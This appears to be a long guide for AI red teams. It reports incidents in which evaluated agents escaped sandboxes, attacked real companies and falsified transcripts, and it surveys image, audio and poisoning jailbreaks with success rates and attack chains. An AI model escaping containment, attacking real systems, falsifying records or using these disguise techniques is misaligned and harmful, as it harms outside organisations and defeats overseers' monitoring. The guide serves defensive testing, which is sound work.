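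In METR's independent investigation, three investigators spent only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The rough scale of the collaboration seems well established because it is based on the stored messages, but the agents' motives are less certain.

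The sandbox had failed in smaller ways for two months. Agents left their first notes in the package service in May, and later that month an internal OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue. The agents' activity broke the service on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it, closed the routes it knew about and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. By the next day the agents had found another way out and started a new message board. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes a company that missed several warnings.

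The message board also shows that resetting machines doesn't erase everything agents leave behind. Each agent had its own container, but they all shared the package service, so a note could outlast the run that produced it. Clearing the service removed the old notes, but agents could still write new ones. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, by making one command appear in place of another. The falsifications were small, but they are a good reason to keep a second record that agents can't alter.

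Two events from OpenAI's training runs are more relevant to testers of computer-use agents than the attack itself. In one, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files behind links it couldn't open, and it tried to reach them by attacking the package service. In the other, an agent had to publish a post on an imitation social media site with a particular time stamp, which the site didn't let users set. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the time from outside the site. Neither task had anything to do with hacking, so exercises involving ordinary office work also need strong isolation.

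#### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own cyber evaluations for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a model might have had internet access. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. All six took place in environments belonging to Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for security risks.

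The prompt told these models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. In one evaluation, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional target properly and attacked the real company, where it obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

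In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it before the registry removed it about an hour later. The model needed an email address to open an account there, and it tried several ways of getting money for a phone number before it found a free email provider. An imitation email service and registry could have kept all of this inside the test. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

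A wider search later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first review had missed because it left out some transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and reports finding nothing else of similar severity.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it had called them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models' reasoning treated the real systems as simulated. Its later assessment found that Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real. When researchers reran the model from points in the transcript and made this evidence clearer, it acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but usually attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened in a properly closed environment. Both explanations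 can be right, but testers can close an open connection much sooner than they can correct a model's reasoning.

#### Google and Meta

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026, also during tests at Irregular. Google told the Wall Street Journal that a fictional target had again shared its name with a real company, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Gemini guessed a password in one run and used credentials found in public repositories in two others. Meta disclosed a case as well, and the trade publication ComplexDiscovery identifies Irregular as the operator of that environment too. The publication also reports an OpenAI case at Irregular, separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

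Irregular described the Google case as "the same issue that was already reported", according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. It had informed the laboratories in late July, but the public learned of the cases one company at a time (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). Because one mistake at a shared contractor exposed several customers at once, the four companies' cases are not four independent measures of how often sandboxes fail.

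Google did not regard its incidents as a fault in the model, because Gemini stopped in all three runs once it had identified the systems as real. Anthropic's internal research model had also stopped on its own, but it continued the attack in most of the runs when Anthropic repeated the episode. Gemini's three stops are better evidence than that single stop, but Google would have to repeat its runs to find out how dependable the behaviour is.

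An agent can act harmfully during a test without escaping from a sandbox. ComplexDiscovery describes a cyber exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately connected the agents to the internet. The institute recorded 19 actions outside the permitted scope, including an unsuccessful attempt by Mythos 5 to influence real software maintainers under false identities. A stronger sandbox would not have helped, because no agent broke out of one. The institute had chosen realism over isolation, so its only remaining protection was to monitor the agents and stop them.

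### What the owners changed

Anthropic now expects cyber evaluations to run without internet access by default. It allows one outside connection, to the model itself, and asks testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to red team the sandbox before the real test begins by letting the model try to escape, under close human supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. Testers instruct the model to stop and report if it succeeds.

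OpenAI is adding independent barriers. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and another in the surrounding infrastructure. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes share. OpenAI assumes that an agent will eventually break one barrier, which is sensible given what happened in July.

Irregular maintains that models need internet access for a full test of their cyber capabilities, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a model that is supposed to research an unfamiliar target, and Anthropic still permits access where outside testers can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. The argument is much weaker for tests of injected instructions, since Liao and colleagues found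 many successful attacks using three copied websites, without using the live web.

Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each challenge has a solution, since an agent with a broken task tends to look for one elsewhere. The prompt should list the permitted targets and actions, and state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. A claim can be false, as it was in Irregular's tests, and a model that discovers this may conclude that the rest of the setting is false too. OpenAI is training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is impossible.

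Anthropic and OpenAI have both expanded live monitoring. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an apparent escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of its most capable models in all evaluations that involve tools. If staff receive a severe alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This addresses the June failure, when the evaluation continued despite an alarm. Engadget reports that Google also worked with Irregular to change its testing process but gave no details.

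The evidence that these measures work comes mostly from the companies themselves. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitors with knowledge of the incident, so they may do less well against a new kind of escape. In OpenAI's early experiments, running the model with the instructions and surrounding software of a released product made it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. If this holds elsewhere, a red team that attacks a complete application faces less danger of an escape than one that tests a bare model.

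Anthropic tested newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. In the original incidents, the live classifiers reliably caught the behaviour. A different monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning after the event, missed Mythos 5 because the model's claims that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. A simple alarm on any connection to an outside address would have avoided this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

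## Attacks carried by images, audio and video

Once the sandbox is closed, testers can attack the model through images, audio and video as well as text. Most of the measurements below concern jailbreaks. Indirect prompt injections can arrive through the same inputs, but jailbreak rates don't predict how often they would work, because a jailbreak has to overcome a refusal, while an injected instruction may be to do something as ordinary as forwarding an email.

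### Instructions written or drawn into an image

The simplest attack is an image containing written instructions, which the model can follow much as it follows typed ones. A filter that checks only typed text misses them.

Microsoft's AI Red Team tested whether a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, would help with illegal activities. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, the model usually refused when testers typed their requests, but it often complied when they overlaid malicious instructions on an image. The testers needed only the ability to send images to the model, which any customer would have. Microsoft attributes this to insufficient safety training, but doesn't name the model or give a success rate. The case therefore shows that such a gap can exist, but not how common it is.

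FigStep, a well-known attack of this type, writes the harmful request into an image as a list and adds a harmless typed message. *Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) reports that it succeeded 36% of the time against GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) tested FigStep and three other families of attack on five models, using 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, with one attempt per request.

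| What the image contains | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-4B | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain written request (FigStep) | 0% | 1% | 13% | 29% | 73% |
| Mirrored text (MML) | 81% | 2% | 90% | 96% | 78% |
| Text in base64 (MML) | 83% | 0% | 41% | 95% | 39% |
| Request divided over a grid of pictures (CS-DJ) | 28% | 32% | 29% | 60% | 84% |
| Invented scene that gives the request a context (VisCo) | 26% | 3% | 24% | 57% | 67% |

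GPT-4V and GPT-4o faced different sets of requests, but a fall from 36% to zero is strong evidence that OpenAI closed this weakness. However, the fix was narrow. GPT-4o refused every plainly written request but answered about four in five when the text was mirrored or encoded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the mirrored and encoded text, but the grid of pictures succeeded in almost a third of cases. A red team that retests only the original attack after a fix could easily miss weaknesses to other attacks.

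FigStep also still works on some newer models. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) gave attackers up to five attempts at each harmful request from HarmBench. FigStep succeeded on 3.8% of requests against GPT-5.2, 10.1% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 45.9% against Claude Haiku 4.5. With a single attempt, the rate for Haiku was still 33%. Sonnet 4.5's 1% comes from a different test with a different judge, but the gap between the two Claude models suggests that one company's models can differ greatly in their vulnerability to the same attack.

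For the newest models, the public evidence comes mainly from their makers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of disallowed requests that combine text and images. Astra generally gave safer answers than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse only on hateful content, and that difference was not statistically significant. The card mentions no mirrored, encoded or divided requests, so the improvement may not extend to the disguises that defeated GPT-4o.

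Pictures can also convey instructions without words. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* presents picture puzzles that models turned into working code. Shown a printer, a person waving and a globe, a model wrote a program that prints "Hello, World". Another puzzle produced a command to delete a file. Some developers protect their applications with optical character recognition (OCR), software that extracts text from pictures so that a text filter can check it. OCR helps against plainly written requests, but it finds nothing to extract from a picture without words.

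NVIDIA demonstrated these puzzles but did not measure how often they work. The attack depends on the model solving the puzzle as the attacker intended. When Azulay and colleagues hid harmful requests in visual riddles, models often misunderstood them.

### Changes computed pixel by pixel

An attacker can also leave a picture looking normal and change its pixels slightly, so that the model's answer changes. Mathematically, the attacker looks for the change *d* that solves this problem:

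maximize P(*y* | *x* + *d*, *q*), subject to |*dᵢ*| ≤ *e* for every *i*

Here *x* is the original picture, written as a list of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The change *d* is a list of the same length, and adding it to *x* gives the picture the model receives. The text that accompanies the picture is *q*, and *y* is the output the attacker wants, such as the opening words of an answer the model would normally refuse to give. P(*y* | *x* + *d*, *q*) is the probability the model assigns to *y* given the altered picture and the text. |*dᵢ*| is the size of the change to the *i*-th number in the list, and *e* is the largest change allowed. If colour values run from 0 to 255 and *e* is 8, no value can change by more than about 3% of the range, which most people wouldn't notice.

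Since *y* usually contains several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Attackers normally use the logarithm of this probability, which turns the product into a sum. They calculate the gradient, a list of how much the logarithm would rise or fall if each colour value increased slightly. Then they move every value a little in the direction that raises the logarithm, trim any change larger than *e*, and repeat.

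A picture of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 colour values. Changing one of them has little effect, but many small changes together can alter the model's answer. Text can't be adjusted this way, because an attacker can replace a token but can't change it slightly. To make one picture work with many requests, the attacker adds up the log-probabilities of the desired answers across a set of requests and maximizes the total. Azulay and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a single image jailbroke a model for several harmful instructions.

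The bound *e* matters only if a person might inspect the picture. A user jailbreaking a chatbot has nobody to deceive and can let the picture turn into coloured static. The bound must be small when someone else will handle the picture, as in an indirect injection. Testers should therefore choose the bound to suit the attacker in their threat model. Results from pictures that look like static are weak evidence about attacks on an unsuspecting user.

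Calculating the gradient requires the model's weights. An attacker without them can compute the picture on an open model and hope that it also works on the target. Researchers have published conflicting evidence on whether it does. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites one paper, "Failures to find transferable image jailbreaks between vision-language models", and another that reports in its title over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Both could be right, because a picture that makes one model misdescribe a scene may work on other models even if a picture that overcomes a refusal does not. Routine compression or resizing can also spoil the attack, because it changes the values the attacker computed.

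These requirements partly explain why Microsoft's team found that crude methods worked as well as computed changes, or better. The team adds that the most effective attacks often combine several tactics against several weaknesses. Even a perfectly computed image is of little use if the application blocks the action it was meant to cause. Microsoft's report cites a study of 100 web pages that may have been designed to evade a machine-learning detector of phishing sites. Their makers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and stretching logos. Computed changes are still worth testing when the product uses an open model, because any attacker can get the weights.

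### Content that appears only after resizing

Applications often shrink large pictures before passing them to the encoder. Chen and colleagues, for example, reduced theirs to at most 768 pixels on the longer side. If software shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height, each block of 16 pixels becomes one pixel. The simplest method keeps one of the 16 and discards the rest. An attacker who knows which pixels are kept can alter just those, so that writing invisible at full size becomes legible in the small copy. Better methods blend neighbouring pixels, which makes the attack harder but doesn't always prevent it, because they may give some pixels much more weight than others.

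The user approves the original image, but the model receives a reduced copy that looks different. A filter can miss the attack too if it checks only the original. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights, only the resizing method and the final size, which they may be able to work out by submitting trial images.

The attack fails if the application reduces pictures to a size the attacker didn't expect or uses a method that gives all the pixels in a block equal weight. Showing the user the reduced copy doesn't stop the hidden message from appearing, but it gives the user a chance to notice it. The application controls both the resizing and what the user sees, so testers have to upload pictures as a customer would. Sending pictures directly to the model skips the resizing that makes the message appear.

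### Spoken instructions, hidden sound and video

Some voice applications transcribe speech and give the model only the words, in which case the safeguards for text apply. Others pass the recording through an audio encoder, so the model also receives pitch, speed and echo.

Kumar and colleagues, who work for the security company Enkrypt AI, tested three models of the second kind. They wrote 1,900 harmful prompts for their image and audio experiments together, and used a small speech generator to read the audio prompts aloud. They then altered the recordings with simple effects that left the words understandable. The most striking results came from questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers:

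| Recording | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain synthetic speech | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% |
| Plain synthetic speech | GPT-4o Audio | 25% |
| Speech with an echo | GPT-4o Audio | 74% |
| Speech with an echo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% |

For general harmful content, most of the effects succeeded less than 10% of the time. This suggests that the models had learned to refuse common harmful requests when spoken too, but not specialist ones. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was inappropriate, and a model may not reliably distinguish a dangerous technical answer from a textbook one. Enkrypt AI also benefits commercially from alarming results, and the tested models date from 2025. The high rates are a good reason to include altered speech in an exercise, but they aren't reliable estimates for current products.

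GPT-4o Audio received speech both with and without the echo, so the step from text to sound can't explain why the echo raised the success rate by 49 percentage points. The model probably fails to recognize when to refuse, since it must have understood a question to answer it. Kumar and colleagues conclude instead that current systems match acoustic patterns and don't understand meaning.

Attackers can also hide an instruction from human listeners. The formula for pictures works for sound if *x* contains the successive values of the sound wave, and this is essentially what Bagdasaryan and colleagues did to PandaGPT. A cruder method plays quiet speech under louder music. Another method transmits a command at a pitch too high for people to hear, and the circuits of some microphones convert it into ordinary sound. This method needs a loudspeaker near a live microphone and doesn't work through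 an uploaded file, because the conversion happens inside the microphone. Background noise and compression can ruin any of these attacks, so testers should try them through the product's real microphone or upload page.

Video has the weaknesses of both images and audio, and its timing adds another. Models commonly examine only a sample of the frames, so an instruction shown for a fraction of a second may reach the model without a viewer noticing. A filter that samples different frames may miss the instruction. The attack is also unreliable, because the model's own sample may skip the frame that contains it. Azulay and colleagues leave video and audio to future work, and none of the success rates in this section come from video. A developer of a video product therefore has to measure its weaknesses largely from scratch.

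### Requests split between modalities

A request can be harmful even when its text and image are each harmless alone. For example, a user might ask how to obtain "the item shown" and attach a picture of the item. A text filter processes only a question about an unnamed object, and an image filter processes only a picture of an object that may be legal to photograph. Only the model combines the two, so both filters can miss the harmful request.

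Kumar and colleagues tested two versions of this. In one, they replaced the dangerous phrase in the typed text with a blank and put the phrase in an image. In the other, called FigStep-Pro, they split dangerous words into pieces and put the pieces in separate pictures, so that OCR never processed a whole word. FigStep-Pro succeeded in up to 89% of attempts on Meta's Llama 4 models for the specialist dangers also used in the audio test, and up to 40.8% for general harmful content. GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V were more resistant, with success rates for the specialist questions peaking between 17% and 24%.

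An attacker can also divide a request by leaving part of it for the model to infer from context. Azulay and colleagues edited pictures to replace a dangerous object with an everyday one, such as a banana, while the rest of the scene still implied the original. They asked the model to work out what the everyday object stood for and then answer a question about it. Within five attempts, the attack succeeded on 45.6% of requests against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11.5% against GPT-5.2.

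Models do much better when the danger is not deliberately disguised. In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on SIUO, a set of 167 cases that each pair harmless text with a harmless picture but together invite an unsafe answer. The models responded safely in 87% to 98% of cases. On another test, with 510 cases in which the danger emerged from several pictures, they responded safely in 65% to 90%. These models can evidently detect danger in a combination, although this seems harder with more pictures. The attacks above add a deliberate puzzle, and solving it may distract the model from what the solution means.

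Splitting a request works only if the model can put the parts back together. The harmful answer also normally comes out as plain text, even when the attacker disguised the question. In Azulay and colleagues' tests of requests written in an invented picture code, a small filter that read only the answers flagged most of the successful attacks.

### Signs in front of a camera

The attacks described so far require someone to send the system a file or play it a sound. If the system has a camera, an attacker can instead hold up a sign. NVIDIA showed a model an image of a person wearing a T-shirt with a line of code on it, and the model wrote the corresponding program. A sign works the same way as any other writing in a picture, but the attacker needs no account, file or network connection. This matters for robots, vehicles and glasses that describe the wearer's surroundings, because their cameras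 capture whatever is in front of them.

The attack is less reliable in the physical world. The writing must be large enough to read at the camera's distance and angle, and glare, movement or rain can obscure it. Tiny computed changes to an image rarely survive printing and photographing. Attackers who use computed patterns therefore usually make them large and conspicuous, and design them to work under many simulated distances and lighting conditions.

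A red team can start by pasting signs into recorded footage, which takes little effort. This leaves out the effects of the lens, lighting and camera motion, so it tends to make the attack look easier than it is. The team should then print the signs that worked and film them in a closed area. Its report should give the distances and angles at which each sign succeeded, because a sign that works only from half a metre is a much smaller problem for a car than for a shop's checkout camera.

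### Poisoned image-caption pairs

An attacker can also corrupt the model through its training data. Vision encoders often learn from huge collections of captioned pictures gathered from the web. In one common method, training moves the vector for each picture closer to the vector for its caption and away from the vectors for other captions. If an attacker publishes many pictures with false captions and a developer collects them for training, the encoder learns the false connection. For example, it might associate a fraudulent company's logo with trusted banks.

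A subtler version adds the same small mark to many unrelated pictures and gives them all captions about one subject. The encoder then works normally on ordinary pictures but misreads any picture with the mark. This hidden weakness is called a backdoor, and the mark is its trigger.

The attacker needs no access to the model, but must get enough bad training pairs past the developer's filters and then wait for the developer to train on them. Later training may weaken what the encoder learned from those pairs.

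Poisoning is especially difficult to find shortly before release, because testers would have to guess the trigger among countless possible marks, and a poisoned model behaves normally in ordinary tests. It is more practical to test the defences against poisoning. The team adds poisoned pairs to a copy of the training data, checks whether the filters remove them, and trains a small model on what remains to see whether it has the backdoor. A company that buys a finished encoder can't do this because it never sees the training data, so it has to rely on the supplier's account of where the data came from.

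### Does safety training on text carry over?

Microsoft's case suggests that many of these results occur because developers have taught models to refuse mainly through text examples. A model may therefore not recognize a request in a picture or recording that it would refuse in text. Azulay and colleagues call this a "cross-modality alignment gap". The best test is to give one model the same request as text and as an image, and change nothing else.

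In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) translated harmful prompts from English into six other languages, then presented each one either as typed text or as an image of black type on a white background. They tested three models on three samples of 140 prompts each. On GPT-4.1-mini, the success rate rose in all seven languages when the prompts became images. The largest increases were in languages with less training data, such as Slovenian (from 2% to 21%) and Valencian (from 1% to 32%). In English, it rose only from 1% to 5%.

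The explanation fits GPT-4.1-mini well. The model could refuse typed Slovenian prompts and usually refused English prompts shown as images, but its safeguards were much weaker against Slovenian prompts shown as images. On Llama 4 Scout, however, English prompts succeeded less often as images (4%) than as text (11%). The translations were also automatic, and GPT-4o judged the answers, with people checking only some of the translations and judgments.

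In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2025) found that images made attacks less effective overall, although they had expected the opposite. Their 26 testers wrote 726 prompts, half with images and half as text-only equivalents that used the same strategy. Seventeen people rated the answers of four models and reported some harm in about 35% of ratings for text prompts, compared with 31% for prompts with images. GPT-4o had the widest gap, at 30% for text and 8% with images, while Qwen VL Plus had a higher rate with images. For both formats, these rates include answers that raters considered only mildly harmful.

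Azulay and colleagues built text versions of their own image attacks. Their full results contain 23 comparisons between an image attack and its text equivalent on the same model, with up to five attempts per request for most attacks. The image version had the higher success rate in 11 comparisons and the text version in 12. Their most quoted result comes from an attack that replaced each word of a request with an invented symbol and supplied a key, while its text version used nonsense words instead of symbols. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, the image version succeeded almost four times as often as the text version.

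| Form of the request | Model | As text | As image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request in Slovenian (Derner and Batistič) | GPT-4.1-mini | 2% | 21% |
| Plain request in English (Derner and Batistič) | Llama 4 Scout | 11% | 4% |
| Prompts written by testers (Ford and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 30% | 8% |
| Prompts written by testers (Ford and colleagues) | Qwen VL Plus | 32% | 45% |
| Code with a key (Azulay and colleagues) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% | 40.9% |
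| Code with a key (Azulay and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| Riddle (Azulay and colleagues) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.6% | 13.8% |

In a broader comparison by Ma and colleagues, all five models were safer under image-based attacks than under text attacks, which is further evidence that models are not always weaker against images. GPT-5.2 scored 97% against image-based attacks and 54% against text attacks. But the two sets of attacks differed, and the text set included long conversations that gradually worked towards a harmful goal. The scoring method also matters, since XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, the project's own web page, lists a worst-case score of 82% for GPT-5.2 against text attacks. The comparison is too loose to show that images are safer, but it shows that text attacks remain a serious problem for models that handle image attacks well.

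Disguise explains many of the attack results that the modality gap cannot. Safety training covers a limited range of examples, while a capable model can understand requests far outside that range, in any modality. The text-only version of Azulay and colleagues' code succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash on 89.3% of requests. Images and sound may be dangerous mainly because they offer many more ways to disguise a request. This would also explain why an echo made speech attacks so much more successful, and why GPT-4o refused plain writing in a picture but not mirrored writing.

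In tests by Chen and colleagues, attaching an image did not by itself weaken GPT-4o's refusals. The model answered 1.3% of their harmful requests when it received only the text, none when they added an unrelated, harmless picture, and 28.4% when they used the grid-of-pictures attack. On Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing scenes related to the request with scenes made for other requests reduced success by about 12 percentage points, so a relevant picture helped the attack somewhat. They didn't detect this effect reliably on the other models.

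They also found that two versions of the grid attack with different white borders and padding had success rates 19 points apart on Gemma-3-4B. That gap is as large as many of the differences attributed to modality, so a study that renders each request in only one style may be measuring the effect of layout rather than modality.

Azulay and colleagues looked for the cause inside open models. When an innocent object replaced a dangerous one in a picture, the internal activity associated with refusal fell sharply in the later layers, but the dangerous idea remained detectable. This preliminary result suggests that a model can understand a dangerous request without refusing it. But they compared a disguised picture with an undisguised one, so the result supports disguise as the cause at least as well as it supports modality.

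A text filter in front of the model can also make the gap look larger than it is, because an outside tester may mistake a blocked typed request for the model's own refusal. The gap can look smaller than it is when a model can't read a picture properly, since it will seem to resist the attack. Azulay and colleagues attribute the weak results of their visual riddles to such misunderstandings, and warn that image attacks may improve as models get better at interpreting pictures.

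Safety training on text seems to carry over in part to images and audio, and the remaining gap varies with the model, the language and the disguise. A red team can find out which explanation applies to its product by repeating each successful image or audio attack as typed text with the same disguise. If the typed version works equally well, training the model on more pictures is unlikely to be enough. The team should also try a harmless picture and several layouts, and record misunderstandings separately from refusals, because a model that misunderstands an attack now may understand it after the next upgrade.

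## Joining steps into a full attack, by hand and by machine

A picture that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction is only part of an attack. The system must also have a harmful action available and carry it out successfully. Red teams therefore try to join weaknesses into an attack chain, a sequence of steps from the attacker's first input to actual harm. Developers can use a working chain to see how much harm a weakness could cause and which step would be easiest to block.

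### The parts of a chain

In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that operate a web browser inside a closed network of imitation websites. In one test, the user asked the agent to browse an online marketplace and ask about an item. The attacking software, also called MUZZLE, placed instructions in a reply to a listing. In the successful runs, the agent read the reply, went to a separate database site, logged in with the user's stored credentials and deleted the table of orders.

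This chain has four parts. *Entry* is the point where the attacker's material reaches the model, here the reply to a listing. The material then *influences* the agent's plan, so the agent pursues the attacker's goal as if it were part of the job. Next, the agent uses a *tool or permission*, here the stored login. The *effect* is the loss of the orders.

Some chains also include *persistence*. If an agent saves the attacker's instruction in its notes, the instruction carries over into later conversations. Changes outside the model can also last. In other runs, Syros and colleagues' agents gave an unauthorized person access to a software repository, or changed the email address on the user's account to one the attacker controlled. Clearing the agent's memory would not undo either change, so testers checking for persistence should inspect accounts and permissions as well as stored notes.

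The type of input often matters only for the entry and influence steps. Once the agent has adopted the attacker's goal, the remaining clicks and commands are the same whether the instruction came from a comment, a picture or a recording. If an attack chain works from a written comment, a team can therefore replace the comment with an image and rerun the remaining steps unchanged.

### Why each step can look innocent

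Security software usually checks one action at a time, such as whether an account may open a file or whether a program may contact an address. In the database attack, the user had given the agent a valid login with permission to delete tables. Syros and colleagues point out that browser protections rely on a human user's judgment and enforce the user's permissions, not the user's intentions. An agent can cause serious harm without bypassing any of these protections.

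*SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with StepJack, an attack that cuts a harmful goal into small instructions and spreads them over linked forum posts. Before the attack, language models score whether each instruction looks safe by itself, and StepJack uses the scores to revise the sequence. In 50 cases from RedTeamCUA, StepJack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 10%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 12% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 14%. These rates are modest, and they differ by only one or two cases. A conspicuous fixed message succeeded in 16% of cases against Opus 4.6 but never against Gemini. Defences that recognize suspicious messages seem to offer less protection when each message looks safe by itself.

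An agent's design can also hide an attack chain. In Agent-E, one of the two agents that Syros and colleagues tested, a planner decides on the steps and a second component carries them out in the browser. The planner is told only whether each step succeeded, so it can't detect that the second component is now following the attacker's instructions. On the repository site, Agent-E adopted the attacker's goal in 9 of 15 runs and completed it in 7. BrowserUse, which plans and acts in a single loop, adopted the goal in 11 of 15 runs but completed it in only 3. Both agents used GPT-4o. The number of runs is small, but the results fit the explanation that an agent that keeps track of its own actions has more chances to recover.

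Sometimes a single routine action is harmful because of what the agent applies it to. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sorts a user's email. An attacker's message tells the agent to mark another message, which contains an important contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. The user then misses the deadline. Marking a message as read is not suspicious by itself. To catch the attack, a check would also have to consider what the user asked for, where the instruction came from and what the other message contained.

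### Two operations at Microsoft

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes an attack chain that Microsoft's AI Red Team built by hand. The team first used prompt injections in languages with little training data to identify internal Python functions in an application. It then used an indirect prompt injection to make the system generate a script that called those functions, ran the code, and extracted private user data.

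A tester who assessed these steps separately might have recorded the first as a minor leak, since function names are harmless by themselves. They became dangerous because the system could also write code that used them, and that code could reach private data. Testing the model alone would have missed the last step. Microsoft doesn't name the product or give the number of attempts, so the case shows that such a chain is possible but not how easily an attacker could repeat it.

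In another operation, the team posed as a scammer and used a language model as part of the attack. The team wrote a jailbreak that assured the model nobody would be harmed and described persuasion tactics. It then connected speech recognition to the model's input and speech synthesis software that could control tone of voice to its output. The finished system could hold a spoken conversation with a victim and try to talk them into something risky.

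Only the jailbreak overcame a safeguard. The speech programs worked normally, and a developer who tested either one alone would have found nothing wrong. The language model handled only text, so the attack didn't depend on a weakness in how models process sound. The voice made the scam usable over a telephone. Microsoft's proof of concept shows that a scammer could assemble these parts, but Microsoft gives no rate at which people fell for the scam, so its persuasiveness remains unmeasured.

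### How the chances combine

The fund manager in the trading example, who plants false stories so that a bank's application will recommend his shares, also needs several steps to succeed. Suppose the red team has estimated the chance that each step will succeed if the earlier ones have. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Step | Invented chance of success |
|---|---|
| The application picks up the false story | 0.6 |
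| The story changes its recommendation to "buy" | 0.5 |
| The recommendation passes the bank's checks | 0.7 |

The chance that one attempt completes the chain is the product of the three:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21

If the manager makes ten independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.79 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.09. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

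1 − (1 − 0.21)¹⁰ ≈ 0.91

A chain that fails about four times out of five is therefore very likely to work for someone who can try it ten times. A defence at any step lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds. If a stricter check reduced the chance of success at the last step from 0.7 to 0.1, the chance of the whole attack succeeding would be 0.03 for one attempt and about 0.26 for ten. Halving the chance of success at any step halves the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so the developer can start with the step that is easiest to fix.

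But real attempts are rarely independent, because they may all fail for the same reason. Suppose the team doesn't know whether the bank's checks are lax or strict, and puts the chance of lax checks at 0.3. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.7 if the checks are lax and never if they are strict. One attempt still has a 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 chance of success, but ten attempts have only about a 0.30 chance, because more attempts don't help if the checks are strict.

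One attempt can also affect the next. The bank may block a news source after the first false story, which makes later stories less likely to get through, but a manager who works out why a story failed can write a better one. Resetting the sandbox before each attempt removes some of these effects and makes results easier to compare, but a real bank isn't reset between attempts. A team should therefore report how its attempts were related and measure success within ten attempts directly, instead of calculating it from the success rate for one.

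Syros and colleagues' results show where chains break in practice. They counted separately the runs in which an agent adopted the attacker's goal and those in which it also achieved it. Against BrowserUse running GPT-4o, MUZZLE made 55 runs covering 11 combinations of user task and hostile goal. The agent adopted the goal in 43 runs (78%) and achieved it in 18 of those (42%), which gives 33% for the whole chain. On the imitation forum, they also compared three models:

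| Model running BrowserUse | Adopted the attacker's goal | Achieved it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

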